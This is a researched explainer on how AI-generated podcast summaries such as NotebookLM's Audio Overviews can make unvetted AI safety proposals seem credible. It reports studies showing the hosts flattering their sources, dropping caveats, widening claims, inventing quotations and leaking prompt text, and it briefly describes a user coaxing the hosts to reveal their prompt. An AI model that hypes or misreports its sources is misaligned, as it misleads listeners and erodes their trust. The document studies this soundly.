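# How AI-generated conversational summaries affect the credibility of unvetted AI safety proposals

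## What are synthetic conversational summaries and unvetted safety proposals?

A synthetic conversational summary is a spoken or written dialogue that a language model generates to explain a document. The best-known kind is the Audio Overview, a podcast that Google's research tool NotebookLM makes from whatever a user uploads. Suppose someone with no background in the field writes a theory of AI alignment, or how to make advanced AI do what people want, and no expert has read it. The writer uploads it to NotebookLM and a few minutes later has a ten-minute recording of two friendly voices discussing it. The writer posts the recording beside the paper, and some people who would never have opened the paper listen to it. They may think better of the theory than it deserves.

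The timings in this example are typical. A researcher at the Australian National University uploaded his own 28-page paper on the history of water regulation in Iran and within minutes got back a seven-minute conversation about it. Willison (2024), a programmer, describes in *NotebookLM’s automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective* how he gave the tool two web pages about himself and his blog and got back an episode of 10 minutes and 45 seconds. The procedure is the same for any text, including a safety theory.

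### Models, alignment and what a summary promises

A language model is a program that has learned to predict which words are likely to come next from a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions such as "write this up as a conversation between two podcast hosts". NotebookLM, which runs on Google's Gemini models, gives the model material from the uploaded documents along with the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Rettberg (2026) notes in *AI-generated podcasts* that the output combines the user's source with the model's general knowledge, so a dialogue about a safety theory can contain background that the theory's author never wrote. Speech software then reads the script in the voices of two hosts.

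Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. It is hard because nobody can write those goals down in full, so developers train on something they can measure, such as how highly people rate an answer. A system can then become very good at earning high ratings without becoming equally good at giving correct answers. AI safety is the wider field, which also includes monitoring AI systems, containing them and preventing their misuse. A safety proposal might be a new training method, a mathematical definition of human values, or a philosophical argument that a certain design could never turn against people. It is unvetted if no competent independent person has checked it.

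When Google launched its conversational summaries, Wang (2024) warned in *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources* that the discussions were "not a comprehensive or objective view of a topic". In its help page *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*, Google promises "an objective reflection of your source content". These statements are compatible because the promise covers only faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports what the hosts say, and not whether the source is right. The difference hardly matters for a chemistry textbook, because other people checked the chemistry long ago. But if only the author has examined a theory, even a perfectly faithful summary repeats the theory's mistakes.

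### From study aid to publication

Google first showed NotebookLM in 2023, under the name Project Tailwind, as a tool for working through one's own documents. It added Audio Overviews on September 11, 2024, with a single style, the "Deep Dive", in which two AI hosts chat about the material. The audio was only in English, listeners could not interrupt, and Wang acknowledged that the hosts sometimes introduced inaccuracies. The feature went viral within weeks. Axios' *Google's AI podcast hosts draw crowds* (2024) attributed this to how well the software imitated people, with its "like"s, "um"s and stock podcast phrases.

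More choice came later. From October 2024 users could tell the hosts beforehand what to focus on and how expert an audience to assume. In September 2025 Google added three formats:

- The Brief, in which a single speaker gives the key points in under two minutes.
- The Critique, in which two hosts offer constructive feedback on a draft.
- The Debate, in which two hosts argue different sides.

Li reports in *NotebookLM rolling new Audio Overview formats* that Google described the Critique format as "an expert review of your sources", though no expert is involved. An author who picks Critique or Debate is at least asking for objections. Deep Dive has remained the default, however, so an author who wants a more searching discussion has to choose another format.

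Other companies sell similar services. Rettberg names Skywork and ElevenLabs, and Adobe's *Listen to a Podcast* describes a podcast feature with a running transcript in Adobe's software. Some of these services let the user edit the script before the software records it, which is useful for fixing errors but would also let an author remove an awkward doubt before anyone hears it.

On July 16, 2026, Google renamed NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook, so earlier research uses the old name. Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, presented it as the same standalone product with closer ties to the rest of Google. Constantin (2026), in *Google renames NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook*, reported that it had reached more than 30 million people and 600,000 organizations, figures that cover the whole tool, not just its podcasts. By then it also made videos, slides, infographics and flashcards,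 and SiliconANGLE's *Google rebrands NotebookLM as Gemini Notebook, focusing on ecosystem and accessibility* (2026) reported plans to bring its abilities into Google Search. Audio Overviews now come in more than 80 languages, and English speakers can interrupt with questions. TestingCatalog's *Gemini Notebook adds Voice Chats and Interactive Reports* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google was adding live voice chats about a user's sources, lecture recording and short educational videos.

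Most of this still fits a private study aid, and Rettberg describes the podcasts as made "for an audience of one". But *NotebookLM adds audio and YouTube support, plus easier sharing of Audio Overviews* (Martin, 2024) announced public share links on September 26, 2024, fifteen days after the launch. Users could already download the file and post it anywhere.

Inception Point AI, a startup led by former Amazon podcast executive Jeanine Wright, took publication much further. Its AI presenters talked about whatever might find listeners, from pollen counts to celebrity biographies, rather than summarizing documents for the people who uploaded them. Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (2025) put the cost at one dollar an episode, with a profit once 20 people had listened, which implies revenue of about five cents a listener. Indicator found 4,749 of the company's shows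 listed on the podcast platform Spreaker. TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* described a staff of eight, at least 175,000 episodes and 12 million downloads, or about 70 downloads an episode. The staff, too few to listen to 3,000 episodes a week, reviewed those on hard news and politics, and the company relied on language models to cross-check the scripts for the rest.

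Reports conflict on whether listeners were told that the hosts were AI. According to TheWrap, every Inception Point host discloses being an AI at the start of the episode, although Apple, Spotify and YouTube did not require it. Podnews picked a knitting show at random for its article *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* and found no disclosure.

Cheap episodes did not add up to a lasting business. By September 2026, according to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026), the network was down to 300 active shows and had stopped trying to make money from them. Wright conceded that some of the publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention" but denied that the catalog itself was a stunt. The company now goes by Liquid Studios and advertises that it transforms existing content, which is closer to what NotebookLM does. The low price still matters to someone with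 a safety theory, who is not trying to earn five cents a listener. Anyone can now afford to publish a professional-sounding program about an idea that no program would have covered before.

Academia.edu, a commercial site where scholars post their papers, automatically turns research into podcasts. TheWrap reported that the site does this without asking authors, who can then opt out. The site's terms of use, as quoted in Daily Nous' *What Will Academia.edu Do with Its New Rights to Your Name* (2025), give it a license to generate AI adaptations of whatever its members upload.

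In the summer of 2025, Bonnie Shucha, who directs the law library at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, received one of these podcasts, a five-minute summary of her 41-page article on the visibility of legal scholarship. She reviewed it in *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works* on the library's blog, WisBlawg. The podcast missed most of the article's main themes and included a plug for Academia.edu that she had never written. The email to Shucha disclosed the use of AI, but the recording did not, and its voice introduced itself as Richard Price, the company's chief executive. An Audio Overview of the same article covered all the major themes.

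This is one scholar's test of one article, but UW–Madison Libraries' *‘Chronicle of Higher Ed’ recounts Law Library director’s challenges* (2026) reports that others have complained too. Price said that engineers were working on improvements. In a follow-up post on WisBlawg (2026), Shucha noted that authors could decide whether the material appeared on their profiles but could not yet correct it. She caught the invented plug because she knew the article and minded being misquoted. Someone who makes a podcast about their own theory knows the text just as well, but has little reason to complain if the hosts are too favorable.

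### How researchers check safety proposals

No official body approves ideas for making AI safe. Proposals earn trust through several kinds of checking, none of them sufficient alone. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to a few researchers, who look for errors and recommend for or against publication but rarely rerun the experiments. Discussion among experts is less formal and can be harsher, since anyone who finds a flaw can point it out at any time. Experiments test whether a method does what its inventors expect. Replication means that other people repeat the work, preferably with different models, to see whether the result holds.

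Safety through debate is a well-examined proposal. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems would argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem from trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent could not find the faulty step. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models helped judges answer questions about texts they could not read. A Google DeepMind team got more mixed results that year on a wider range of tasks. It was still unclear whether debate would work on systems far more capable than their judges.

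The original proposal appeared as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, and Barnes and Christiano published their objection on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site. Both choices were normal. Peer review takes months, and the models under study may be outdated by the time it ends. Part of the field also developed outside universities, among independent researchers and small nonprofits who worked out their ideas on forums such as LessWrong, where comments served as peer review. And many safety arguments concern systems that do not exist yet, so they fit poorly in journals that expect measurements. A newcomer therefore cannot judge a proposal by its venue. Important work and amateur theories can appear on the same sites in the same format, although moderators reject some submissions.

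A proposal is unvetted if nobody independent and competent has checked it. This doesn't make it unorthodox, meaning far from what most researchers think, or wrong. Every sound idea is unvetted when its author finishes it, and wrong ideas sometimes pass peer review. Experts may have scrutinized an unorthodox idea for years and never checked a conventional one. The complaint about a flattering podcast therefore applies even if the theory later turns out to be true, because listeners who become more confident while nobody has checked anything have no good reason for the extra confidence.

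### The claim as a chain

The worry about synthetic summaries of unvetted proposals has four links:

1. The summary endorses the proposal. The hosts present it as important or convincing, where a neutral summary would only report what the author claims.
2. Listeners believe the proposal more than they would have after reading the paper or a plain abstract.
3. The proposal spreads. People share the recording, cite the theory or build on it.
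4. The text enters training data. The paper, a transcript or the discussion around them ends up in the pretraining corpus of a later model and affects what that model produces about alignment.

Each of the four links can fail separately. Listeners may discount the hosts' enthusiastic praise, as they would in an advertisement. Listeners who are convinced may tell nobody. A popular recording may lead to no written text, or developers may filter the text out before training. If each link had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held (a made-up figure), all four would hold about 24% of the time.

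That arithmetic overstates how much the links depend on one another. Software collects web pages for training regardless of whether anyone believed them, so a transcript could reach a later model without having persuaded anyone. Harm can also occur before the last link. If a podcast persuades one donor to fund a theory nobody has checked, it has already done damage at the second link.

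## How does a document become an enthusiastic conversation?

Whether the hosts endorse a proposal depends partly on choices Google made before the author uploaded the document. Google's developers have explained many of these choices in interviews, but they have not published the prompt (the written instructions that the model receives along with the document), so parts of the process have to be inferred.

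### From document to script

Steven Johnson, a science and technology writer who became the tool's editorial director, listed the steps in a 2024 interview that Willison quotes. The model writes an outline and revises it, then writes a detailed script, critiques it and revises that too. Near the end it adds what Johnson called disfluencies, meaning the pauses, "like"s and bits of banter that people produce when they talk without a script. Speech software then turns the script into audio.

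Most of the waiting time goes into writing the script. In Google's podcast interview *NotebookLM elevates your understanding of anything*, product director Simon Tokumine said that AI agents spend about five minutes planning, criticizing and reworking it. Generating the speech is much quicker. In *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation*, Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi (2024) reported that their model turned a script with marked speakers into two minutes of dialogue in under three seconds on a single chip. At that rate, a ten-minute episode would take about 15 seconds.

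When the model criticizes its own work, it seems to be judging whether the script will hold a listener's attention, rather than whether the ideas are sound. Tokumine described the agents as looking for the "right interesting dimensions to really engage you". Johnson summed up the command in Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* (2024) as "Make it interesting; whatever it is, make it interesting". The prompt includes instructions to pull out the most interesting things in the source and to use helpful metaphors if the material is complicated. Neither man mentioned a step that checks whether the source is right.

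This could distort a safety theory even if every sentence the hosts speak is faithful to it. A model that selects for interest would tend to keep an amateur paper's claim to have solved alignment and drop the paragraph on limitations, since these are probably the most and least interesting parts. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had a milder complaint of this kind after *Scientific American* sent her an episode about one of her own papers. She said the hosts had made a big deal of a small case study on a Brazilian language, which the paper had not done.

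Raiza Martin, who led the NotebookLM team, acknowledged that Google shapes the material. In Sequoia Capital's *Google NotebookLM’s Raiza Martin and Jason Spielman on Creating Delightful AI Podcast*, she described a component between the upload and the podcast, called Content Studio, where the team takes "some editorial liberty".

Tokumine said that each host has a detailed persona, because without one the dialogue went back to sounding like the average chatbot. He wanted one host to stand in for the listener and ask questions while the other, the expert, answered them. But Rettberg found that the hosts in the finished episodes switched between asking and explaining fairly randomly and had almost equal speaking time across 20 episodes.

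One user, Jaden Geller, tried to uncover the prompt by steering the hosts into discussing their own instructions. They described a rule to stay neutral on controversial topics and an ideal listener who values efficiency. Willison says only that this potentially reveals some details of the prompt. This caution is warranted because a model can invent plausible instructions. If the neutrality rule is real, it may not help much with an obscure safety theory, since too few people have read the theory for it to be controversial.

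The system has also changed since the developers gave their first interviews. The Decoder reported that Google had moved to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with agents using "metaprompting" (models writing instructions for models), and was switching to speech that Gemini generates directly. Sood (2026) reports in *Google just made NotebookLM a lot more useful with its biggest upgrade* that the whole tool moved to Gemini 3.5 in June 2026. The interviews are therefore a better guide to what Google wanted than to how an episode made today will turn out.

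### Why the hosts sound casual and pleased

Borsos and colleagues mention that the same speech research supported Illuminate, another Google product, which generates formal discussions of research papers, but the Audio Overviews team chose casual talk. Tokumine disliked the crisp, efficient voice assistants that Google and other companies had built and found them tiring. He believed that people learn best when they feel relaxed and can connect with information emotionally, and that "um"s and "ah"s slow the flow of information enough for a listener to keep up. He cited no experiments for these beliefs.

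Some users asked Google to turn the "um"s down. Johnson replied that they were wrong about what they wanted, because nobody can bear to listen to two robots talking to each other. The hesitations come from the script and from the audio model's training. In *How NotebookLM Was Made*, an October 2024 Latent Space interview, the engineer Usama Bin Shafqat explained that the script signals where a pause or a laugh would make sense and the audio model imitates human breathing and intonation. Borsos and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, then on a much smaller set of unscripted conversations between voice actors, which included hesitations.

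*Scientific American* reported that the team also deliberately chose a positive default tone, which the tool applied to everything, whether or not it was suitable. Johnson said they wanted it to sound like a great radio show whose presenters are interested in the subject. Martin told Latent Space that the format was "pretty peppy" and that the hosts would probably find a silver lining in a sad topic. She said that comparing two retirement plans is dull, but when the hosts do it "you'd think it was like the best thing ever invented". She also recalled that Google employees had turned their quarterly self-assessments into episodes and told her how good they felt going into meetings with their managers.

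So the developers knew about and enjoyed the hosts' flattery, and their quality checks would not have discouraged it. Shafqat said the team held many listening sessions before bringing in outside raters to score episodes on several scales. The hosts weren't supposed to make things up or be insensitive, but being entertaining was the "central tenet". Martin also listed groundedness, consistency and whether an episode followed the Deep Dive structure. An entertaining and faithful episode about a hopeless theory would pass all of these checks.

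Shafqat did say, however, that too much agreement between the hosts is "not fun to listen to". He said the team therefore created tension by holding information back and setting up differing opinions. But this tension is a storytelling device. Two hosts can disagree about which part of a theory is the most exciting without either asking whether it works.

Early users noticed the flattery at once. Willison found the episode about himself so complimentary that it made his "British toes curl with embarrassment". Boucher, in *AI Lore Books Deep Dive With NotebookLM*, describes "seductive flattery" in episodes about his own life and work, and says that he got tired of it and made one about his books instead. But both men had uploaded pages about themselves, which people usually write to present themselves well. Some of the praise may therefore have been faithful to the source, and we can't tell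 from their reactions alone how much enthusiasm the tool added.

### Four texts and a blank page

Rettberg's study comes closer to separating them. She uploaded texts chosen to expose the system's habits, a method she calls "synthetic probes" after the researcher Gabriele de Seta. Four of the texts came from cultures or periods far from the middle-class American world that the hosts' voices suggest, and the fifth was a blank page. She used the Deep Dive style for all five.

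The first text was a set of Norwegian papers for a humanities faculty board meeting at her own university, Bergen. The hosts began by withholding the university's name "to protect privacy", although such papers are public in Norway. They said that a new master's program was drawing applicants "here in the US". Then one host described the university's income as a pie, with a big slice from student fees, a smaller one from the government, and slivers from donations and external grants. The other host concluded that the university must be pretty reliant on tuition, and the first agreed.

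That is nearly the opposite of the truth. Norwegian public universities charge European students no tuition and get most of their money from the government. Rettberg thinks the model filled in the American pattern from its general knowledge. The second host then drew a sensible conclusion from the mistake, which made the mistake sound more convincing. The model could misrepresent a safety theory in a similar way if the theory's author uses a standard term in an unusual sense and the model supplies the usual one. Finding out how often episodes contain errors would require a count over many documents.

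The second text was a rude Norwegian joke that depends on a word that means both "mouse" and "vagina". The pun disappeared in English, but one host still said "I see where this is going", and the two went on to discuss why people love stories about wishes. The third was a blog post about rappers, written in African American Vernacular English, which the hosts changed to standard American English even when quoting it directly.

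The fourth was the 1817 edition of Jane Marcet's *Conversations on Chemistry*, a textbook written as a dialogue. When a pupil says that all bodies consist of fire, air, earth and water, her teacher, Mrs. B., tells her to forget that idea. The hosts made no such corrections. They called the book "mind blowing", jumped between loosely connected topics with phrases such as "here's the real kicker", and told listeners to stay curious. Rettberg writes that the hosts are enthusiastic about everything and never criticize or object to a source's claims.

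This last finding is her own interpretation of the episodes, without independent coders. Her texts also gave the hosts few chances to object, since a joke or a faculty board's minutes and budgets contain little for an outsider to dispute. The chemistry book is the best test because much of its science is out of date. The hosts did at least remark on how far science has come since 1817, which gently implies that the book is wrong in places.

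The blank page is the most informative probe. Rettberg made 20 episodes from it. Most sounded convincing, but in several the hosts read out parts of what seem to be their instructions. One host praised how the document tackled "topic redacted, awaiting remaining source material". The other was especially struck by its mention of "at least one specific detail or quote that the listener will find memorable". Evidently the instructions called for a striking detail, and the model repeated that instruction because the page contained no such detail. This fits Johnson's description of the prompt, and it is better evidence than Geller's transcript because Rettberg had not asked the hosts about their instructions.

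In another episode, the model followed the order by inventing a quotation. A host quoted the document as reading "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance", and added "Chills, right?" Rettberg searched the web and the books in the Internet Archive but could not find the sentence. In a third episode, the only quotation was "xx", which the hosts treated as a mysterious recurring motif. In a fourth, a host invented a memory of walking straight past a friend while staring at a phone.

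This kind of test can show what a system is able to do. A single quotation invented from a blank page proves that quotations in an episode need not come from the source, and the praise for that page cannot have been a response to its contents. But a blank page is an unusual input, and a model given a real paper has to invent less. Rettberg alone chose the texts, generated the episodes and interpreted them. Her study cannot show how often hosts overpraise a 30-page technical argument, and it does not cover the other styles or AI safety proposals. She did publish the recordings and transcripts, so others can check her interpretation.

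### Can the hosts recognize nonsense?

In autumn 2024 someone uploaded a long file to NotebookLM containing only the words "poop" and "fart", repeated a thousand times. Axios reported that the hosts spent ten minutes discussing whether the document might be a comment on the absurdity of life, and brought up Andy Warhol and Marcel Duchamp. Martin saw the episode online late one evening and was afraid she would have to wake the engineers over a safety problem. She told Sequoia Capital that after listening she thought "Well done, NotebookLM", which was a fair judgment of the episode as entertainment.

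The hosts don't take everything seriously. One of them asked whether this was "just someone messing with us", and they ended by suggesting that "sometimes a poop is just a poop". In the clip that Latent Space played, they discussed a spoof research paper that consists of the word "chicken", calling it baffling and joking that it contained more chicken than a KFC buffet. Martin said that nobody had told them to be funny.

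The tool can therefore notice nonsense. A weak safety proposal is harder to catch because it looks like serious work. It has definitions, section headings, references and perhaps some equations, and its flaw may be a single assumption that an expert would question. Spotting that flaw takes much more knowledge than noticing that a text is meaningless. Even when the hosts said the document might be a joke, they kept discussing it for ten minutes. The developers haven't described any step that would let the model decline to make an episode because the document isn't worth one.

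### Approval without a verdict

Google promises objectivity, without "subjective opinions from the AI hosts". The hosts can follow this rule and still seem to approve of an idea. For example, a document might claim that an AI trained to love symmetry could never deceive anyone because a lie is asymmetrical. One host explains the idea. The other says, "Wow, so it literally can't lie?" and the first replies, "Exactly." Neither has said that the theory is correct, but the author's guess now sounds like a fact that two intelligent people agree on.

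Rettberg's transcripts are full of these small agreements, such as "right", "yeah" and "exactly". Agreement between two people counts for something if they formed their views separately, but the hosts didn't. Shafqat said the team had tried both a single prompt for the whole conversation and separate prompts for the two personas. He did not say which version Google released, but the same system writes both parts in either case. The voices are so alike that Rettberg's transcription software, which is normally good at telling speakers apart, could not distinguish them.

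Similarly, people who call an idea mind-blowing usually believe it, since a claim that seems false is more likely to annoy them than to amaze them. The hosts sound surprised because the prompt asks for surprising material and the model generates the reaction, so their surprise doesn't show that anyone believes the idea.

The name "Deep Dive" suggests that the document has depth. It also suggests that a producer chose this subject over others, as on an ordinary podcast, but the only person who chose it was the one who uploaded the file. The hosts sometimes partly disclose this by saying that a listener sent in the material, as they did with the Norwegian joke and the chicken paper.

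The hosts almost always end by asking what the listener thinks or encouraging further questions. Rettberg points out that it is odd for hosts to raise no objections and then praise the habit of asking questions. Although the invitation sounds open-minded, it treats the theory as worth more thought and leaves listeners to look for flaws after hearing none.

Even the hosts' cautious remarks may be part of the performance. Rettberg notes that they often sound unsure, with frequent use of "I think" and "you know". In one episode generated from a document with no words in it, a host reminded listeners that the document offered only one particular perspective. Listeners therefore can't assume that a caveat like this means the model found a weakness.

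### Asking for criticism

On its help page, Google suggests the Critique style for material "like an essay or design doc", and Li quotes Google's promise of feedback "to help you improve your material". This style suits a draft with fixable problems, but it assumes that the draft is worth fixing. If a theory rests on a fatal mistake, the useful advice is to give it up, and a format built around improvement may never produce that advice.

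Debate guarantees that listeners hear some opposition, which Deep Dive does not. But the hosts take opposite sides whatever the merits, so they argue fluently for hopeless theories as well as against sound ones. A listener might reasonably conclude that experts are divided on a theory even when no expert has read it.

Users can also type their own instructions. Johnson told *Scientific American* that he had uploaded an article of his own and asked the hosts to criticize its author relentlessly, in the manner of an insult comic. The hosts did so, and questioned whether he had done any research. A sentence of instruction can therefore reverse the default pleasant tone. But the insults were no better a guide to Johnson's article than praise would have been, because he had asked for them. The author of a safety theory can instead ask the hosts to concentrate on its strengths. The author can look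 up the custom prompt in the notebook afterward, but a person who has only the downloaded recording cannot see it.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how Deep Dive, Critique and Debate episodes treat weak documents. Researchers could easily run one by taking a few dozen safety proposals in which experts have found a serious flaw, along with corrected versions, and generating several episodes of each in every style. They could then count how often the hosts name the real flaw and how often they report one that isn't there. The corrected versions are essential because they would show whether Critique hosts respond to real flaws or find fault with every document.

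## Does the conversation say what the document says?

Even without praising a proposal, hosts can make it look stronger by misreporting what its author wrote. In an invented example, a safety paper includes the sentence "In our tests on two small models, a penalty for withholding information reduced deceptive answers, and it may also do so in larger models." A host reports this as "So if you penalize an AI for hiding things, it stops lying." The listener believes that researchers have a tested way to stop AI systems from lying, probably including the chatbot on the listener's phone. The tests showed only that the penalty reduced deceptive answers in two small models, and its effect on larger ones is a guess.

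A conversation can misreport its source in three ways:

- Adding means saying something that the source does not contain. The host would have done this by remarking that AI companies were eager to try the penalty.
- Dropping a caveat means leaving out a doubt, a condition or a limitation. The host left out the author's "may".
- Widening means stretching a claim to more cases, or to a bigger effect, than the source reports. Two small models became "an AI", and fewer lies became none.

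Additions are the easiest changes to catch, because a checker can take each statement in the transcript and look for it in the paper. This doesn't work for a dropped qualification, such as a missing "may", because it isn't in the transcript to look up. The checker has to start from the paper and see whether each qualification appears in the transcript.

### Why faithfulness is no defense

A statement can be true and still unfaithful to its source. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) gives an example from NotebookLM. In a podcast generated from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, the hosts mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. They were right, but the paper could not have mentioned ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2017.

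The reverse case, a faithful summary of a mistaken theory, matters more for unvetted proposals. Columbia Journalism Review's *Plotting with Podcasts* warned that people who want to deceive could exploit the tool. They could do so even when it works correctly, because an accurate summary of a misleading document also misleads.

Faithfulness scores can penalize the remark a listener most needs. The scale that Dutta and colleagues gave their human raters assigns the lowest mark, 1 out of 5, to a statement that contradicts the document. A host who correctly said that a theory's main proof fails would therefore score 1.

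### Scoring each turn

Dutta and colleagues work at Adobe Research, and Adobe sells its own podcast feature. They collected 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, 300 from each of five domains (academic, legal, policy, financial and medical), and had five language models turn them into podcast scripts in which a host asked questions and an expert answered. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored every turn (one speaker's stretch of speech) from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the document explicitly supported everything in the turn, and a 3 meant that the turn had some connection to the document but included unsupported claims or examples.

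The score of a transcript is the average over its turns:

f = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

Here m is the number of turns and each r is the score of one turn. GPT-4o's scripts scored highest, averaging 3.89, and those of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored lowest, averaging 3.55.

An average of 3.89 could mean that nearly every turn strayed a little from the document, or that 28% of the turns were entirely ungrounded and the rest were perfect. A single serious error hardly affects the score. If 39 turns out of 40 are perfect and the other contains an invented proof, the transcript still gets 4.9.

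The academic documents, which were preprints, had the lowest average of the five domains (3.38, against 4.05 for policy). They also most resemble a typical safety paper. Dutta and colleagues suggest that a model's prior knowledge of a field affects how closely it follows the document. An obscure theory could be summarized more faithfully because it has no famous legacy for the hosts to bring up, or less faithfully because it may use familiar terms in unusual senses.

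One of their examples shows how an addition can amount to an endorsement. Discussing a coursework handout on environmental health, the host called the subject "such a critical topic these days" and asked why understanding human impacts on the environment was so important. The remark is harmless here, but a host who said the same about an amateur's alignment theory would be vouching for its importance without any support from the text.

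GPT-4o's scores may be unreliable, particularly because it was also judging its own scripts, so the researchers checked them in two ways. They repeated part of the scoring with a Qwen model as judge, which also preferred GPT-4o's scripts to Qwen's. They also had ten students rate 328 turns from 30 of the documents. The students agreed fairly well (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.63, so GPT-4o's scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in theirs. The best of the older automatic measures, which counts shared words, had a correlation of 0.43. GPT-4o is a good enough judge for comparing averages over hundreds of documents, but its score for a single turn would be a poor reason to trust or reject that turn.

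All five models date from 2024 and were already old when the study appeared in July 2026. The researchers also generated the scripts with their own setup, which lacked the outlining and rewriting that Google's developers describe. The 3.89 therefore doesn't measure how faithful an Audio Overview is today.

### Catching and repairing errors

Dutta and colleagues also built a remedy called catch-n-repair. After the main model writes a turn, a smaller model compares it with the document and labels it faithful or unfaithful. The main model rewrites any unfaithful turn, using only facts stated in the document, before the conversation continues. Without immediate repair, later turns can build on a mistake, as when one of Rettberg's hosts drew a conclusion from the other's invented account of a university's income.

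The researchers told a Llama model to depart from its documents, had it score the results, and trained the smaller model on about 27,000 of the scored turns. The smaller model was still weak at detecting unfaithful turns, with an F1 score of 67%. This score combines the share of unfaithful turns the model caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

The researchers tried the method on 40 new documents. GPT-4o's average rose from 4.2 to 4.4 for the 20 from the original five domains, and from 4.0 to 4.4 for the 20 from other areas, such as business practices. The other models improved too, and the scripts covered nearly as much of each document's important content as before.

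These gains are modest and come mostly from removing additions. The smaller model processes one turn at a time, so it cannot detect a limitation that no turn mentions. If a host raised a sound objection to an unsound theory, the method would tend to remove the objection.

### Do newer systems still add things?

Newer models appear to invent much less, at least when they answer set questions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about cancer research papers with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which NotebookLM has used, produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers. Both left things out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most of the four models tested. But a question about a paper's methods leaves less room for invention than a request for ten minutes of lively conversation.

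*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested NotebookLM's written answers on up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. Two of its 15 answers contained unsupported material, compared with 40% of those from ChatGPT and Gemini. The exact rates are unreliable because there were so few answers and only one person coded them.

The tools presented opinions as facts, though they seldom invented names or numbers. For example, a senator's view at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift. In a summary of an unvetted proposal, it removes phrases like "the author argues that", which may be the only sign that nobody else has agreed with the claim.

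### When authors and experts listen

Philip Moons of the University of Leuven and colleagues (2025) asked authors to judge Audio Overviews of their own work. Optics and Photonics News' *AI-Generated Podcasts for Science Communication* describes the method. They took ten articles from the *European Journal of Cardiovascular Nursing*, five of them original research, and asked NotebookLM for a "deep-dive conversation" about each. They used eight episodes unchanged and remade two with extra instructions. The episodes lasted 5 to 17 minutes. Each author listened without knowing that the hosts were AI, filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview three days later.

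Most authors found the episodes reliable and easy to understand, but they also reported errors. One episode confused the management of heart failure with its diagnosis. Others misused or mispronounced medical terms, left out context, or called findings "amazing" and "groundbreaking". One author considered only 80% of an episode relevant and the rest filler.

The researchers asked the authors whether they would be surprised to learn that AI had made the podcast, and five said yes and five said no. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) announced that half the authors had thought the podcasters were human, though the researchers had not asked this directly. Some who suspected AI mentioned a lack of "um"s, even though Google had worked hard to include them.

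The study is small and tested the tool under good conditions. The papers had already passed peer review, and Moons, who edits the journal they came from, hoped to use such podcasts for science communication. Authors readily notice a wrong term but may be worse at noticing a missing caveat, because they know what they meant and can fill it in. Some of these authors still objected to hype about their own findings, but someone who has spent years on an unpublished theory of alignment may be less inclined to object to hype about it.

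Two planetary scientists, Ian Flynn and Sean Peters, made Audio Overviews of three published papers on Martian volcanism: a five-page letter, a 29-page research article and a 23-page review. Their own article, *The Usefulness of NotebookLM's Audio Overview for Planetary Scientists*, appeared in October 2025 (title as given in the University of Pittsburgh's *Dr. Ian Flynn's AI-Focused Article Promoted by AGU*, 2026). According to Pittwire's *AI-generated 'podcasts' are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher* (2026), they liked the plain language and found the analogies "fairly accurate and creative". But all three episodes contained errors, always at the end.

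In the episode about the letter, the hosts went from the identification of a volcanic feature to liquid water and possible life on Mars, neither of which was a conclusion of the letter. Other errors were subtler and harder for a nonexpert to detect. Three episodes are too few to establish a rule, but the errors' position would make sense if the hosts end with what a finding might mean, where they have less material from the paper to draw on. At that point in an episode about a safety theory, they would probably be discussing what the world would look like if the theory worked.

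### From one study to everyone

Widening is harder to hear than an invented claim about Mars. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured it in written summaries. (This is Uwe Peters, a philosopher, not Flynn's coauthor.) They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, made from 200 abstracts and 100 full articles in leading science and medical journals. Human coders looked for three changes:

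- A result about particular people became a statement about a whole category, such as "children like sweets".
- A past-tense result became a present-tense one, so that "reduced" turned into "reduces".
- A description became advice about what doctors or governments should do.

In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the dose, the period or the placebo.

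For the 100 medical articles, the researchers also had summaries by experts writing for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of containing a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). That is a large effect, though the ratio of probabilities is smaller than the ratio of odds. If, hypothetically, 25% of the experts' summaries contained such a conclusion, about 62% of the models' would. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

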